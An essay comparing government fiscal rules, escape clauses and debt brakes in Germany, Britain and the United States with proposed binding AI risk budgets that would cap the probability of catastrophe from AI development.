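# Fiscal rules, escape clauses and debt brakes as precedent for binding AI risk budgets

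## Why governments limit their own borrowing, and what an AI risk budget would be

A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. An AI risk budget would similarly cap the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may impose over a stated period. AI risk budgets are still mostly a proposal, but fiscal rules are common and some are decades old. Their record is relevant because both kinds of limit share a weakness, since the people bound by them often have the power to change them.

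A government runs a deficit when it spends more than it collects in a year, and it borrows the difference. Its debt is what it still owes from past borrowing. A government that collects 95 billion and spends 100 billion has a deficit of 5 billion, and if it owed 60 billion at the start of the year, it owes 65 billion at the end. Interest on debt counts as spending, so past deficits make new ones more likely. Economists usually quote deficits and debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

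By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, more than twice as many as at the start of the century, according to the International Monetary Fund working paper *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Most of these countries cap the debt, the deficit or both, and the average country has 2.8 rules. More than two thirds of the rules have an escape clause, which lets the government suspend or exceed the limit in stated circumstances such as a war, a natural disaster or a severe recession. About fifty countries used such a clause or suspended their rules when the pandemic arrived in 2020. Two thirds of countries have rewritten their rules since then, but Alonso and colleagues found that in many cases compliance did not improve. The count of 122 is based on rules as written, since *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) records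 the legal arrangements and not how well they work.

### Borrowing too much

Borrowing can be sound policy, so the popularity of these limits needs explaining. The usual benchmark is a 1979 model by the economist Robert Barro, which is the starting point for *The Political Economy of Government Debt*, a survey by Alesina and Passalacqua (2015). In Barro's model, taxes damage the economy, and the damage grows faster than the tax rate. To minimize this damage, a government should hold the tax rate steady, borrowing in wars and slumps and repaying in ordinary years. Debt as a share of GDP then rises and falls with events but has no upward trend.

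In practice, governments do the first half of this. Debt in the United States and Britain rose in wars and recessions, as the theory says it should. But from the 1970s it also rose in many rich countries in peacetime. In Italy and Greece it rose sharply through the 1980s and 1990s, while both economies were growing fairly fast. Belgium and Ireland entered the 1990s owing well over 100 per cent of GDP, a level normally seen after a major war. Italy and Portugal ran a deficit in every year from 1960 to 2011. The United States ran one in 92 per cent of those years, France in 90 per cent, the United Kingdom in 84 per cent and Norway in 4 per cent. These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because they don't adjust for recessions and because a growing economy can run a small deficit indefinitely without its debt ratio rising. The peacetime rise in debt ratios is stronger evidence. Economists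 call this pattern deficit bias, the tendency of governments to borrow more than their own voters would choose over the long run.

The three standard explanations of deficit bias assume that everyone involved, including voters, understands what is happening. Another explanation is that voters like spending, dislike taxes and fail to notice the eventual cost. Alesina and Passalacqua find this too simple, and the studies they collect fit it poorly. Voters seem, if anything, slightly more inclined to punish deficits than to reward them, and one influential study found surges in spending before elections only in new democracies.

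### A plan that its maker will want to abandon

The best-known of the three is time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan now is one its maker will want to abandon later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained it with the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. The government announces that it will put up no dams or levees, and that anyone who builds there does so at their own risk. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can foresee that once the houses are standing, the sensible choice for the government will be to protect them. So people build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Only a law against building on the flood plain would have prevented this.

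The general argument uses two periods. In the first, the government picks a policy π₁ and the public makes a decision x₁; in the second, they choose π₂ and x₂. The public bases x₁ partly on the π₂ it expects. A government planning both policies at the start takes that influence into account, but a government choosing π₂ afresh in the second period ignores it, because x₁ can no longer change. The two choices of π₂ will therefore differ unless the public's early decisions do not respond to expected policy or do not affect welfare.

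The official who orders the levee weighs the future correctly but has no incentive to count the effect that other people's expectations of the decision had years before. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia is not the cause. In their inflation example, a government can lower unemployment only by surprising people with inflation. It keeps trying, people come to expect it, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

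Their paper deals with inflation, patents and tax credits, not public debt, but its argument extends easily to borrowing limits. A limit that people believe in brings many of its benefits early, because lenders accept lower interest and ministries and regional governments plan without expecting a rescue. By the time a recession or election arrives, the government has already had those benefits, and only the disadvantages of keeping the limit remain.

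It is less clear how much actual debt time inconsistency explains. Alesina and Passalacqua mention a 2008 model by Klein, Krusell and Ríos-Rull in which governments that cannot bind themselves end up with almost the same debt as governments that can, because each government considers how its successor will react to its borrowing, and this holds total debt down. Time inconsistency probably does more to explain why a limit is hard to keep than why debt was high to begin with.

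### Borrowing to tie a successor's hands

A government that expects to lose an election may also borrow to limit what the next one can do. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, model a government that favours low public spending and knows that a bigger spender will replace it. By cutting taxes and borrowing, it leaves its successor with a debt to service and less money for programmes. Public spending ends up between the levels that the two governments would choose if each ruled permanently. If the conservatives are stubborn enough, as the model defines stubbornness, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in power.

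The same logic gives a left-wing government a reason to run a surplus, leaving money in the treasury that its tax-cutting successor will be tempted to spend. Alesina and Passalacqua observe that the model therefore predicts which governments will run deficits, but not that governments in general will.

Political disagreement creates a general bias towards borrowing only if it is about what to buy. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that alternate in office at random and want to spend on different things, such as defence and domestic programmes. In the extreme case, where a party cares only about defence and has an even chance of re-election, a dollar it leaves for tomorrow has only a half chance of being spent on defence, so it prefers to spend that dollar today. Borrowing allows it to do so. The model rules out default,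 so the next government must repay the debt, quite possibly by cutting domestic programmes that the borrowing party never wanted. The other party reasons the same way in office, so debt builds up whoever governs. It builds up faster the more the parties disagree and the less likely the incumbent is to be re-elected, and a government certain of re-election would not borrow at all.

*Voting on the Budget Deficit*, by the same two economists, Tabellini and Alesina, examines what happens when people vote on the budget directly. Today's majority cannot be sure what tomorrow's majority will want, so it may vote for a deficit for the same reasons the parties had. Voters who had to decide before knowing which side they would be on would do best with a balanced budget. But a constitutional amendment requiring one, they found, "is not durable under majority rule", because a majority that wants to borrow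 also has the votes to repeal it.

### Splitting the bill

The remaining explanation is the common-pool problem, which does not depend on elections or the passage of time. People overuse a shared resource because each user gets the whole benefit of their use but bears only part of the resulting loss. Barry Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen applied this idea to legislatures in 1981. As Alesina and Passalacqua summarise the model, the voters of one district get all the benefit of a local project but pay only 1/N of its cost, where N is the number of districts. Every representative therefore asks for projects that are not worth what they cost the country, and the budget grows with N.

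A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose n groups share a treasury, and each pays an equal share of total spending. A group that spends x on its own projects gains B ln(x), where B measures how much the group values those projects. The logarithm makes each additional billion worth less than the one before.

A group deciding for itself keeps spending until the last billion is worth only what the group pays for it. The last billion is worth B/x and the group pays 1/n of its cost, so the group stops at x = nB. If the groups agreed on what was best for all of them together, each would stop when the last billion was worth its full cost, which happens when B/x = 1, or x = B. A group deciding for itself therefore spends n times the efficient amount.

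With five groups and B set at 10, the figures in billions are these:

| Situation | Total spending | Each group's bill | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five spend 10 | 50 | 10 | 13.0 each |
| All five spend 50 | 250 | 50 | −10.9 each |
| One spends 50, four spend 10 | 90 | 18 | 21.1 for the one, 5.0 for each of the four |
| One spends 10, four spend 50 | 210 | 42 | −19.0 for the one, −2.9 for each of the four |

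(Only the differences between the net gains are meaningful, because the zero point of a logarithm depends on the units.) Every group is 23.9 billion worse off when all of them overspend than when all hold back, but no group can improve its own position by holding back alone. Whether the others hold back or overspend, a group gains 8.1 billion by spending 50 billion instead of holding back, and this costs each of the others 8 billion.

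The overspending described so far happens within a single year, and the groups could in principle pay for it with taxes. *Debts and Deficits with Fragmented Fiscal Policymaking* (Velasco 2000) extends the argument to debt by letting the groups draw on future revenue as well. Whatever one group leaves in the treasury, another can take, so no group has a reason to save. Debt rises to the most that lenders will allow, and from then on the country pays high taxes just to service it.

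That extreme ending comes from the model, but milder versions of the pattern appear in data. In the studies that Alesina and Passalacqua cite, American cities with larger councils spend more than otherwise similar cities, and governments with more spending ministers keep looser control of their budgets. These findings are better evidence for the overspending than for the debt.

### Five AI developers and one allowance

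Now let x be risk instead of money. It is the yearly probability of catastrophe, in hundredths of a percentage point, that one AI developer imposes on the world by training and releasing its systems. A developer that accepts more risk can test less and sell sooner, so its gain B ln(x) rises with x, though by less and less. With five developers and B set at 2, the efficient risk is 2 hundredths of a point each, or 0.1 per cent a year in total. Developers that decide for themselves will each choose 10 hundredths, or 0.5 per cent a year in total.

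If a regulator fixed the total at 0.1 per cent, someone would still have to divide it among the five developers. An undivided allowance is itself a common pool, like Velasco's treasury, because any developer can take the risk that another refrains from taking.

Translating the model from money to risk requires several assumptions, some of them very strong. The developers must all be alike, somebody must be able to measure x, and the risks must add up. Adding them is about right for small and unrelated probabilities, but wrong if all five developers would fail for the same reason. The model also assumes that every developer will impose some risk, because a logarithm falls without limit as x approaches zero, so it cannot represent a company that decides not to build the system.

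The assumption that matters most, I think most readers would agree on reflection, concerns who pays.

In the model, the five developers together bear the whole cost of a catastrophe, but in reality nearly all of it would fall on other people. If the developers bore only a tenth of the harm, each would face a fiftieth of the cost of its own risk instead of a fifth, and would choose fifty times the efficient level of risk instead of five times. Developers that bear all the harm would gain from a cap at the efficient level and have good reason to defend it. If they bore only a tenth, they would do best as a group with a cap ten times as high, so they would share an interest in getting it raised.

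### What a risk budget would contain

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest thing to an AI risk budget in the literature. Most of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' safety policies. The paper proposes that each developer set a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. It describes this tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A company that cares most about coding, for instance, could allocate more of its budget to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

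The tolerance then has to become something engineers can check. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, triggers a requirement for a particular level of security. Together, the score threshold and the security requirement are meant to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1 per cent. A developer that cannot reach the required security has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues concede that nobody can yet link test scores to real harm with much confidence.

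They also think that regulators should set the tolerance, through a democratic process, as happens in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the absence of an AI regulator they would have developers set their own tolerances for now. But five developers with a tolerance of 0.1 per cent each add up to 0.5 per cent, which is why an AI risk budget has to cover all of them at once. (The term has other uses. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give a "risk budget" to a single AI system and divide it among the system's data, hardware and models.)

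Developers had not got this far by the end of 2025. The leading companies do publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular AI capabilities. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. No company stated its risk tolerance as probability times severity, and none explained how it had arrived at a tolerance. Some gave a severity threshold but no clear probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if thousands of people were killed or gravely injured, or if economic losses ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but did not set a tolerance for loss of control over an AI system.

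Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both papers, so the review grades companies against a template that two of its own authors helped write. Still, anyone can check whether a document contains a probability. The omission matters because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. Some companies had already loosened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

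### The arithmetic of a cumulative cap

Suppose the budget allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year for ten years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through all ten is 0.999 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.990. The cumulative risk is what remains, 0.996 per cent. It comes to just under 1 per cent because a risk in the seventh year counts only if the first six have gone well. If the yearly risks p₁, p₂ and so on differ, the total over T years is

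1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T).

Under a cap of 0.1 per cent a year, a single year at 1 per cent uses up a whole decade's allowance, and the other nine years at 0.1 per cent bring the total risk to 1.9 per cent. Even without exceptions, the cap allows a total risk of 9.5 per cent over a century.

Whether a cap of 0.1 per cent a year is strict or lax depends a great deal on what counts as a catastrophe and who does the estimating. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. Ten per cent over five years is about 2.1 per cent a year, so any one of those 18 risks would exceed the cap by a factor of about twenty. But the survey counted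 a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04 per cent a year, well below the cap.

A decision-maker who found the cap inconvenient could therefore get around it without changing the number, by defining catastrophe more narrowly or choosing a more optimistic panel of experts. This might happen when a rival is ahead or a very valuable system is nearly ready, and the people who chose 0.1 per cent in a calmer year are no longer in charge. Governments have written hundreds of limits on their own borrowing and have faced similar situations many times, so their experience bears on what stops a later decision-maker from raising the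 cap.

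## Rules that exempt public investment, 1969 to 2009

A golden rule is a fiscal rule that allows a government to borrow only for public investment, such as roads, schools and railways. Taxes must cover the rest of the budget, including salaries and pensions. Germany put a golden rule into its constitution in 1969, and Britain adopted one in 1997. By the end of 2009, Britain had suspended its rule and Germany had voted to replace its own.

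The economic case for exempting public investment is that later taxpayers share the benefit of a bridge, so they may fairly share its cost. Suppose a town builds a bridge for 100 million that lasts fifty years. If the town raises all the money in taxes at once, today's taxpayers pay for crossings that other people will make decades later. If it borrows the money and repays 2 million a year, each year's taxpayers pay for one year's use of the bridge, plus interest, and the debt is paid off by the time the bridge wears out.

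There is also a political argument for exempting investment from the limit. Voters take longer to notice a cut in investment than a cut in services (Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow, *The fiscal rules and policy framework*, 2009), so a government short of money is tempted to cut investment first. The exemption weakens that temptation.

Baumann, Dönnebrink and Kastrop (2008), three economists at the German finance ministry, were less convinced by the case for exempting public investment. In *A Concept for a New Budget Rule for Germany*, they argued that later taxpayers in an ageing country will already be paying for the pensions of today's workers, and that borrowing for public investment adds to those taxpayers' burden.

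### Germany's Article 115

From 1969, Article 115 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, capped the federal government's net borrowing at the amount it budgeted for investment. An earlier rule had tied loans to particular projects, according to Germany's central bank (Bundesbank 2007). The 1969 rule was also meant to help the government steer the economy, so it allowed an exception to avert "a disturbance of the overall economic equilibrium".

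The cap counted gross investment, which is everything the government spent on investment in a year, without subtracting depreciation (the wear on roads and buildings the state already owned).

A hypothetical government has assets worth 1,000 billion and debts of 500 billion. Its assets lose 5 per cent of their value each year, and it invests 40 billion a year. In the first year depreciation is 50 billion, so the assets shrink by 10 billion, but the gross rule still lets the government borrow 40 billion. If it borrows that much every year, after ten years its assets are worth 920 billion and its debt is 900 billion. Under a rule that counted investment net of depreciation, it would have to repay debt as its assets shrank, and would owe 420 billion after ten years.

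If a government invests I in a year and its assets depreciate by D, the value of those assets changes by I − D. A rule that exempts gross investment lets debt rise by I, so the government's net worth can fall by D every year. A rule that exempts only net investment lets debt rise by I − D, so borrowing the full amount leaves net worth unchanged.

Germany's public accounts moved in the same direction as those in the example. According to the Bundesbank's *The development of government investment* (2009), net investment by all levels of government had been slightly negative since 2003. The government's fixed assets fell from 61 per cent of GDP in the early 1980s to 44 per cent in 2007, while public debt rose from 17.5 per cent in 1970 to 65 per cent in 2007. The Bundesbank thinks the records probably overstate depreciation, because they did not fully track small public bodies that had left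 the government sector. Even so, it concluded that the state had largely used up its net worth.

The definition of investment was also loose. It included grants to private companies and transfers to other countries, though neither left the government with an asset. Even so, Baumann and colleagues found that federal borrowing had exceeded the limit of gross investment in almost half the years since 1970. Once a government declared a disturbance, it faced no ceiling on borrowing and had no obligation to repay the money in good years.

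The 2004 budget became the test case. It provided 24.6 billion euros for investment. Parliament first authorised 29.3 billion of borrowing and later raised the figure to 43.5 billion, more than 75 per cent over the limit. A group of 293 opposition members of parliament challenged the budget, but the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them (*Action of CDS/CSU and FDP against Federal Budget 2004 unsuccessful*, 2007). The majority gave parliament wide latitude to judge the state of the economy and found the government's reasons defensible, given weak growth and high unemployment.

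The same majority wrote that Article 115 "has not proved effective in reality" as a control on borrowing, and that only legislators with the power to amend the constitution could fix it. The court had called in 1989 for a proper legal definition of investment, but parliament had only copied the existing administrative definition into a statute. Of the three judges who dissented, two would have deducted depreciation and sales of public property, and the third would have counted only net investment.

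A stricter definition of investment would not have changed the 2004 result. It would have made the overshoot larger, but the exception had no upper limit. Counting investment gross allowed too much borrowing in ordinary years, and the exception allowed it in bad years. The rule also failed to protect investment, which fell from just over 4.5 per cent of GDP in the early 1970s to 1.5 per cent in 2008. In *Staatsverschuldung wirksam begrenzen* (2007), Germany's Council of Economic Experts (the Sachverständigenrat) also judged Article 115 unsuitable as a brake on debt, but it wanted to keep a golden rule and count investment net. The finance ministry preferred a budget close to balance, and the replacement that parliament adopted in 2009 was nearer to the ministry's view.

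### Britain and the dates of the economic cycle

Gordon Brown, Britain's finance minister from 1997, avoided both defects of the German rule. His golden rule counted investment net of depreciation. It also required the current budget, which excludes investment, to balance on average over an economic cycle, so surpluses in good years had to cover deficits in bad ones. A companion rule required net public debt to stay below 40 per cent of GDP. But the Treasury, Brown's own ministry, decided when the cycle began and ended.

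The Treasury dated the start of each economic cycle from when its estimate of the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy could sustainably produce, turned from negative to positive. Until July 2005 it dated the current cycle from 1999, though a minister had told Parliament a year earlier that this date was provisional (Hansard 2004). Revised statistics then suggested that the economy had not been running below its sustainable level in early 1999, so the Treasury moved the start back to 1997. This added two years of surpluses, worth £12.5 billion (Emmerson 2005, *Bending the rules?*), without any change in the government's actual finances.

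An economist at the CBI, the employers' federation, told Public Finance that the revision was too small to justify redating the economic cycle and that the Treasury should stop acting as "judge and jury" on its own performance (*Anger as Brown redefines economic cycle*, 2005). Emmerson, then deputy director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found the new date reasonable but worried that cynics would doubt whether Brown would have accepted a revision that made the rule harder to meet.

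Whether the redating changed the result depends on when the cycle ended and when the calculation is done. The estimates below come from Frayne's *Meeting the fiscal rules?* (2005), Public Finance's *Brown meets golden rule after re-dating cycle* (2007), and Chote and colleagues.

| Cycle | Year of estimate | Balance over the cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 to 2005–06 | 2005 | −£2.4 billion | Frayne |
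| 1997–98 to 2005–06 | 2005 | +£10.3 billion | Frayne |
| 1997–98 to 2008–09 | 2005 | +£12.3 billion | Frayne |
| 1999–2000 to 2006–07 | 2007 | −£3.5 billion | Public Finance |
| 1997–98 to 2006–07 | 2007 | almost +£10 billion | Public Finance |
| 1999–2000 to 2005–06 | 2009 | in surplus | Chote and colleagues |

In 2005 and 2007, dating the start of the economic cycle earlier seemed to make the difference between Brown missing his rule and meeting it. By 2009 it no longer did, if the cycle had ended in 2005–06 as the Treasury once expected. Chote and colleagues therefore concluded that, with hindsight, the redating had not determined whether Brown met his rule. It still hurt the rule's credibility because it came when he looked likely to miss. In a *Financial Times* survey of independent economists at the start of 2007, almost none still used the rules to judge the public finances.

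The government could also get around the debt ceiling through the Private Finance Initiative, under which a private firm built a school or hospital and the government paid to use it for decades. If accountants decided that the firm bore most of the risks and rewards of ownership, the building stayed off the public balance sheet. By November 2008, £38 billion of the £62.8 billion invested through the initiative, or 60 per cent, was off the balance sheet. Heald (2008), in *The Implications of the Delayed Switch to IFRS*, found that the share by value was 98 per cent in health and only 12 per cent in transport. Public bodies could exploit two competing accounting standards, and hospitals and councils knew the government would not normally approve a deal that appeared on their books.

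Counting these deals as public debt would not, on its own, have broken the ceiling. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *What if all PFI deals were brought on balance sheets?* estimates that including all of them would have added about 2.5 per cent of GDP to net debt in March 2010. Adding that to the March 2008 figure of 36.5 per cent gives 39 per cent. The larger harm was probably in the choice of projects, since officials had a reason to prefer private finance even where ordinary borrowing was cheaper.

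The financial crisis ended both rules. In November 2008 the government suspended them and promised instead to improve the budget each year once the economy recovered. The Treasury now expected debt to peak at 57.4 per cent of GDP. Chote and colleagues thought the suspension sensible, because even the low debt that the Treasury had forecast in 2002 would not have kept the country under 40 per cent after a shock of this size. But they feared that the loss of credibility in easier years would make lenders charge more now. Later finance ministers changed their targets frequently, according to the Economics Observatory's *What are fiscal rules and how have they worked in the UK?*

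### Exempting AI systems that reduce risk

An AI risk budget would face similar demands for an exemption. A defensive cybersecurity model finds flaws in software so that its owners can repair them before an attack, and an automated safety researcher might find ways to control more powerful systems. Both also carry some risk. If that risk counts against a developer's allowance, the developer must hold back something profitable to make room, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A developer short of allowance would probably cut its defensive work first, much as governments cut investment, so there is a good case for treating these systems differently.

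How differently depends on what the regulator counts. Take a cap of 0.1 per cent a year for all developers together, or 10 hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose a defensive cybersecurity model adds 3 hundredths, because attackers will use it too, and removes 4 hundredths by blocking attacks that other developers' systems make possible. The regulator could count the model's gross risk, which is 3. It could exempt the model and count nothing. Or it could count the net risk, 3 minus 4, which would give developers an extra hundredth to use elsewhere. If they use everything the regulator allows, the totals in hundredths of a point are these:

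| What the regulator counts | Left for other systems | Actual total if the model removes 4 | Actual total if it removes only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross risk (3) | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Net risk (−1) | 11 | 10 | 13 |

Gross counting is strict here because it leaves out a benefit, whereas in Germany it was lax because it left out a cost. It keeps the total under the cap even if the benefit is only a quarter of the estimate. But if the estimate is right, 4 hundredths go unused and the developer gets no reward for defensive work. Net counting uses the cap exactly if the estimate is right, but overshoots it by 30 per cent if the model removes only 1 hundredth.

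The benefit may also shrink over time. If attackers adapt and the protection halves each year, from 4 to 2 to 1, while the added risk stays at 3, the model does more harm than good from its second year. A permanent exemption based on the first year would repeat the German mistake of ignoring depreciation. Baumann and colleagues warned that governments have an incentive to underestimate depreciation, and an AI developer would have the same incentive to underestimate how fast its model's protection fades.

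Deciding which systems qualify is harder still. A model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and which side gains more depends on who gets access first and how quickly owners install fixes. A model that can do safety research on its own can probably also help build more capable systems. The same model can therefore raise risk in one use and lower it in another, and its users may change how they use it after the regulator approves it.

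Germany had a milder form of this problem. Baumann and colleagues feared that a wider definition of investment would "open the floodgates" to spending on health, childcare and security, since a minister can call any of these an investment in the future. An AI company can argue just as flexibly that it needs the most powerful models to study their dangers, or that the world is safer if a careful company leads. Either claim might be true, but accepting them would exempt most of what a leading developer does.

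Safety research also raises a problem of timing. It reduces risk years later, if at all, so a developer would want to offset this year's risk against later reductions, as Brown offset deficits against surpluses. Somebody would have to decide which years to count together, and the British redating suggests that even a defensible decision reduces trust when it is made by the party that benefits. Later reductions also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before them.

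The safer default is to count gross risk when a developer releases a system, and to credit a reduction only after an outside body has measured it. For Germany's new infrastructure fund, the Bundesbank's *Government investment* (2026) similarly recommends checking for extra investment in the final accounts as well as in the budget plan. Prevented risk is much harder to measure than construction, though, because when a defensive model prevents a catastrophe, there is nothing to count. Many useful systems would therefore get no credit for years, and their developers could fairly complain.

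## The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit targets in the United States, 1985 to 1990

In December 1985 the United States adopted the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings. The act capped the entire federal deficit, with no exception for investment. The cap was to fall each year until it reached zero in 1991, and it was backed by automatic spending cuts. Congress loosened the cap in 1987 and abandoned it in 1990.

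The deficit for fiscal year 1985 was $212 billion, or 5.1 per cent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). (The American fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The act made no cuts itself but left Congress and the president to agree later on which taxes to raise or which spending to cut, with a worse outcome if they failed.

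### How the trigger worked

Each August, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, forecast the deficit for the coming fiscal year. Where their estimates differed, they took the average. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviewed the forecast and reported how much spending had to be cut. The president then had to order exactly those cuts. Congress had until October to pass its own savings. The agencies updated their report to include these savings but kept their August assumptions about the economy. If the forecast still missed the target, the cuts became final on 15 October.

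These automatic cuts are called sequestration. Half of each cut fell on defence and half on everything else, and within each half every programme lost the same percentage. But the act exempted Social Security (public pensions), Medicaid (health care for the poor), food stamps and much else, so the remaining programmes had to lose more. Gramm later said the aim was to have the threat "force compromise and action", never to make the cuts. The Congressional Research Service points out that the exemptions worked against that aim, because defenders of an exempt programme had less reason to compromise.

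From 1987 the act required cuts only if the forecast deficit exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, in which case the whole excess had to be cut. In August 1986 the president's budget director expected to forecast a 1987 deficit of "a little over $154 billion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deficit Figures Signal Need for Gramm-Rudman Cuts*. The target was $144 billion, so lowering the forecast from $155 billion to $154 billion could avoid $11 billion in cuts.

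### Bowsher v. Synar

By that August the trigger was no longer automatic. On 7 July 1986, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down because of the Comptroller General's role. Only Congress could initiate the Comptroller General's removal, yet the act let that officer dictate an order to the president. Deciding how to carry out a law is an executive power, and the Constitution does not let Congress keep control of an official who exercises it. The targets remained in force, but any cuts now needed a fresh vote in Congress.

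Congress revised the trigger in September 1987, giving the decision to the director of OMB. CBO could now only advise, as its director later told a House subcommittee (Holtz-Eakin 2004, *Reforming the Federal Budget Process*). The change solved the constitutional problem but removed a useful check, because the two agencies no longer averaged their estimates and CBO described OMB's as typically more optimistic than its own.

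The same law raised the 1988 target by a third and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The table gives the targets, the deficits forecast in each president's budget and the actual deficits, in billions of dollars. The forecasts and outcomes from 1987 onwards come from Brookings' *Budgeted and Actual Revenues, Budget Authority, Outlays, and Deficits* (2017), and the 1986 outcome from Holtz-Eakin.

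| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | President's forecast | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 180 (before the act) | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 143.6 | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 107.8 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 129.5 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 92.5 | 220 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 63.1 | 269 |

The revised deficit targets fell to $28 billion in 1992 and zero in 1993. The actual deficit in 1993 was $255 billion, according to GAO's *Budget Reconciliation* (1994).

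### Meeting the forecast and missing the target

Each year from 1987 to 1991, the president's budget forecast a deficit below the target then in force, three times by less than a billion dollars. The actual deficit exceeded the target every time. The law required the president to propose a budget that met the target, so forecasts just below it are unsurprising. But optimism does not fully explain the misses. In early 1990 the Congressional Budget Office, whose forecasts were usually more pessimistic, still expected a deficit of $138 billion for that year, which was $82 billion too low.

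The bigger flaw was that missing the target had no consequences. After October, only the next year's deficit forecast mattered. Congress did not have to make up the overshoot later, so it had an incentive to move spending into any year whose deficit no longer counted.

Many federal employees were due to be paid in the first week of October 1989, which would have added to the fiscal 1990 deficit. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney had his department pay its staff on 29 September instead, which moved the cost into fiscal 1989. A *Washington Post* editorial suggested paying everyone their entire 1990 salary on 30 September to eliminate the deficit. *Shifts From One Year to Another* (1990), an annotated text of the budget laws, reprints the editorial.

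Congress had banned such savings in 1987. The Senate's version of the ban relied on estimates from the budget committees, but House negotiators insisted on a version that exempted any law that merely stated that its shift served an approved purpose, such as greater efficiency. One law passed that December declared a whole title exempt.

Asset sales were another way to meet the target. Selling a government loan brings in cash this year and gives up the repayments in later years, so it reduces one year's deficit but does little for the government's finances. In 1990 the economist Robert Reischauer estimated that half of the deficit reduction under the act came from one-time savings of this kind (Auerbach 2008, *Federal Budget Rules*). Auerbach found that the laws Congress passed in these years raised revenue and cut spending on balance, so the targets may have had some effect even though the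 government missed them all.

### A cut too large to carry out

A recession began in the summer of 1990. That October, the Office of Management and Budget forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for 1991, against a target of $64 billion. The law therefore required $83 billion of cuts, taking 34.7 per cent from eligible defence programmes and 31.6 per cent from eligible non-defence programmes.

The further the government was from its target, the larger the cut it faced and the less likely anyone was to carry it out. The threat of a $15 billion cut might have pushed Congress into a compromise that met the target. A cut of a third would have been so damaging that the obvious way out was to change the law, and members of Congress had the votes to do it. They could foresee this in calmer years too, just as the people building houses on a flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example could foresee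 that the government would build levees to protect them. Auerbach concludes that American budget rules stop operating once they require something too far from what Congress wants.

The threat of automatic spending cuts forced President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders to negotiate. After talks at Andrews Air Force Base, they agreed on about $500 billion of savings over five years, but they also replaced the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings system that had created the threat.

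### Limiting decisions instead of outcomes

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 divided the budget into two parts. It put annual caps on discretionary spending, such as defence and research, which Congress decides each year. Mandatory spending, such as Medicare (health insurance for the elderly), goes to whoever qualifies under existing law. For mandatory spending and taxes, the act set a pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rule under which the new laws passed in a year could not, taken together, increase the deficit. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept the running total on a "scorecard". Breaking either limit triggered automatic cuts only in that part of the budget.

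Suppose a recession reduces tax revenue by $50 billion. Under the 1985 act, the forecast deficit rises by 50 and Congress has to find 50 billion in the middle of a recession. Under the 1990 act, it has to do nothing. If Congress itself cuts taxes by 50 billion, it has to find the money elsewhere, even when the economy is booming and the forecast looks good. (The European Union later made a similar move, from limits on deficits towards limits on spending.)

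The case for limiting decisions is that legislators control their votes but not the economy. When they break the rule, everyone can see which law broke it, and the penalty stays in proportion to that law. The early record was good. Between 1991 and 1997, total discretionary spending hardly rose in cash terms, and the PAYGO scorecard ended each session of Congress at zero or in credit, according to Holtz-Eakin. The president ordered only two sequestrations of discretionary spending, both in fiscal year 1991. Congress cancelled one, and the other saved $1.4 million.

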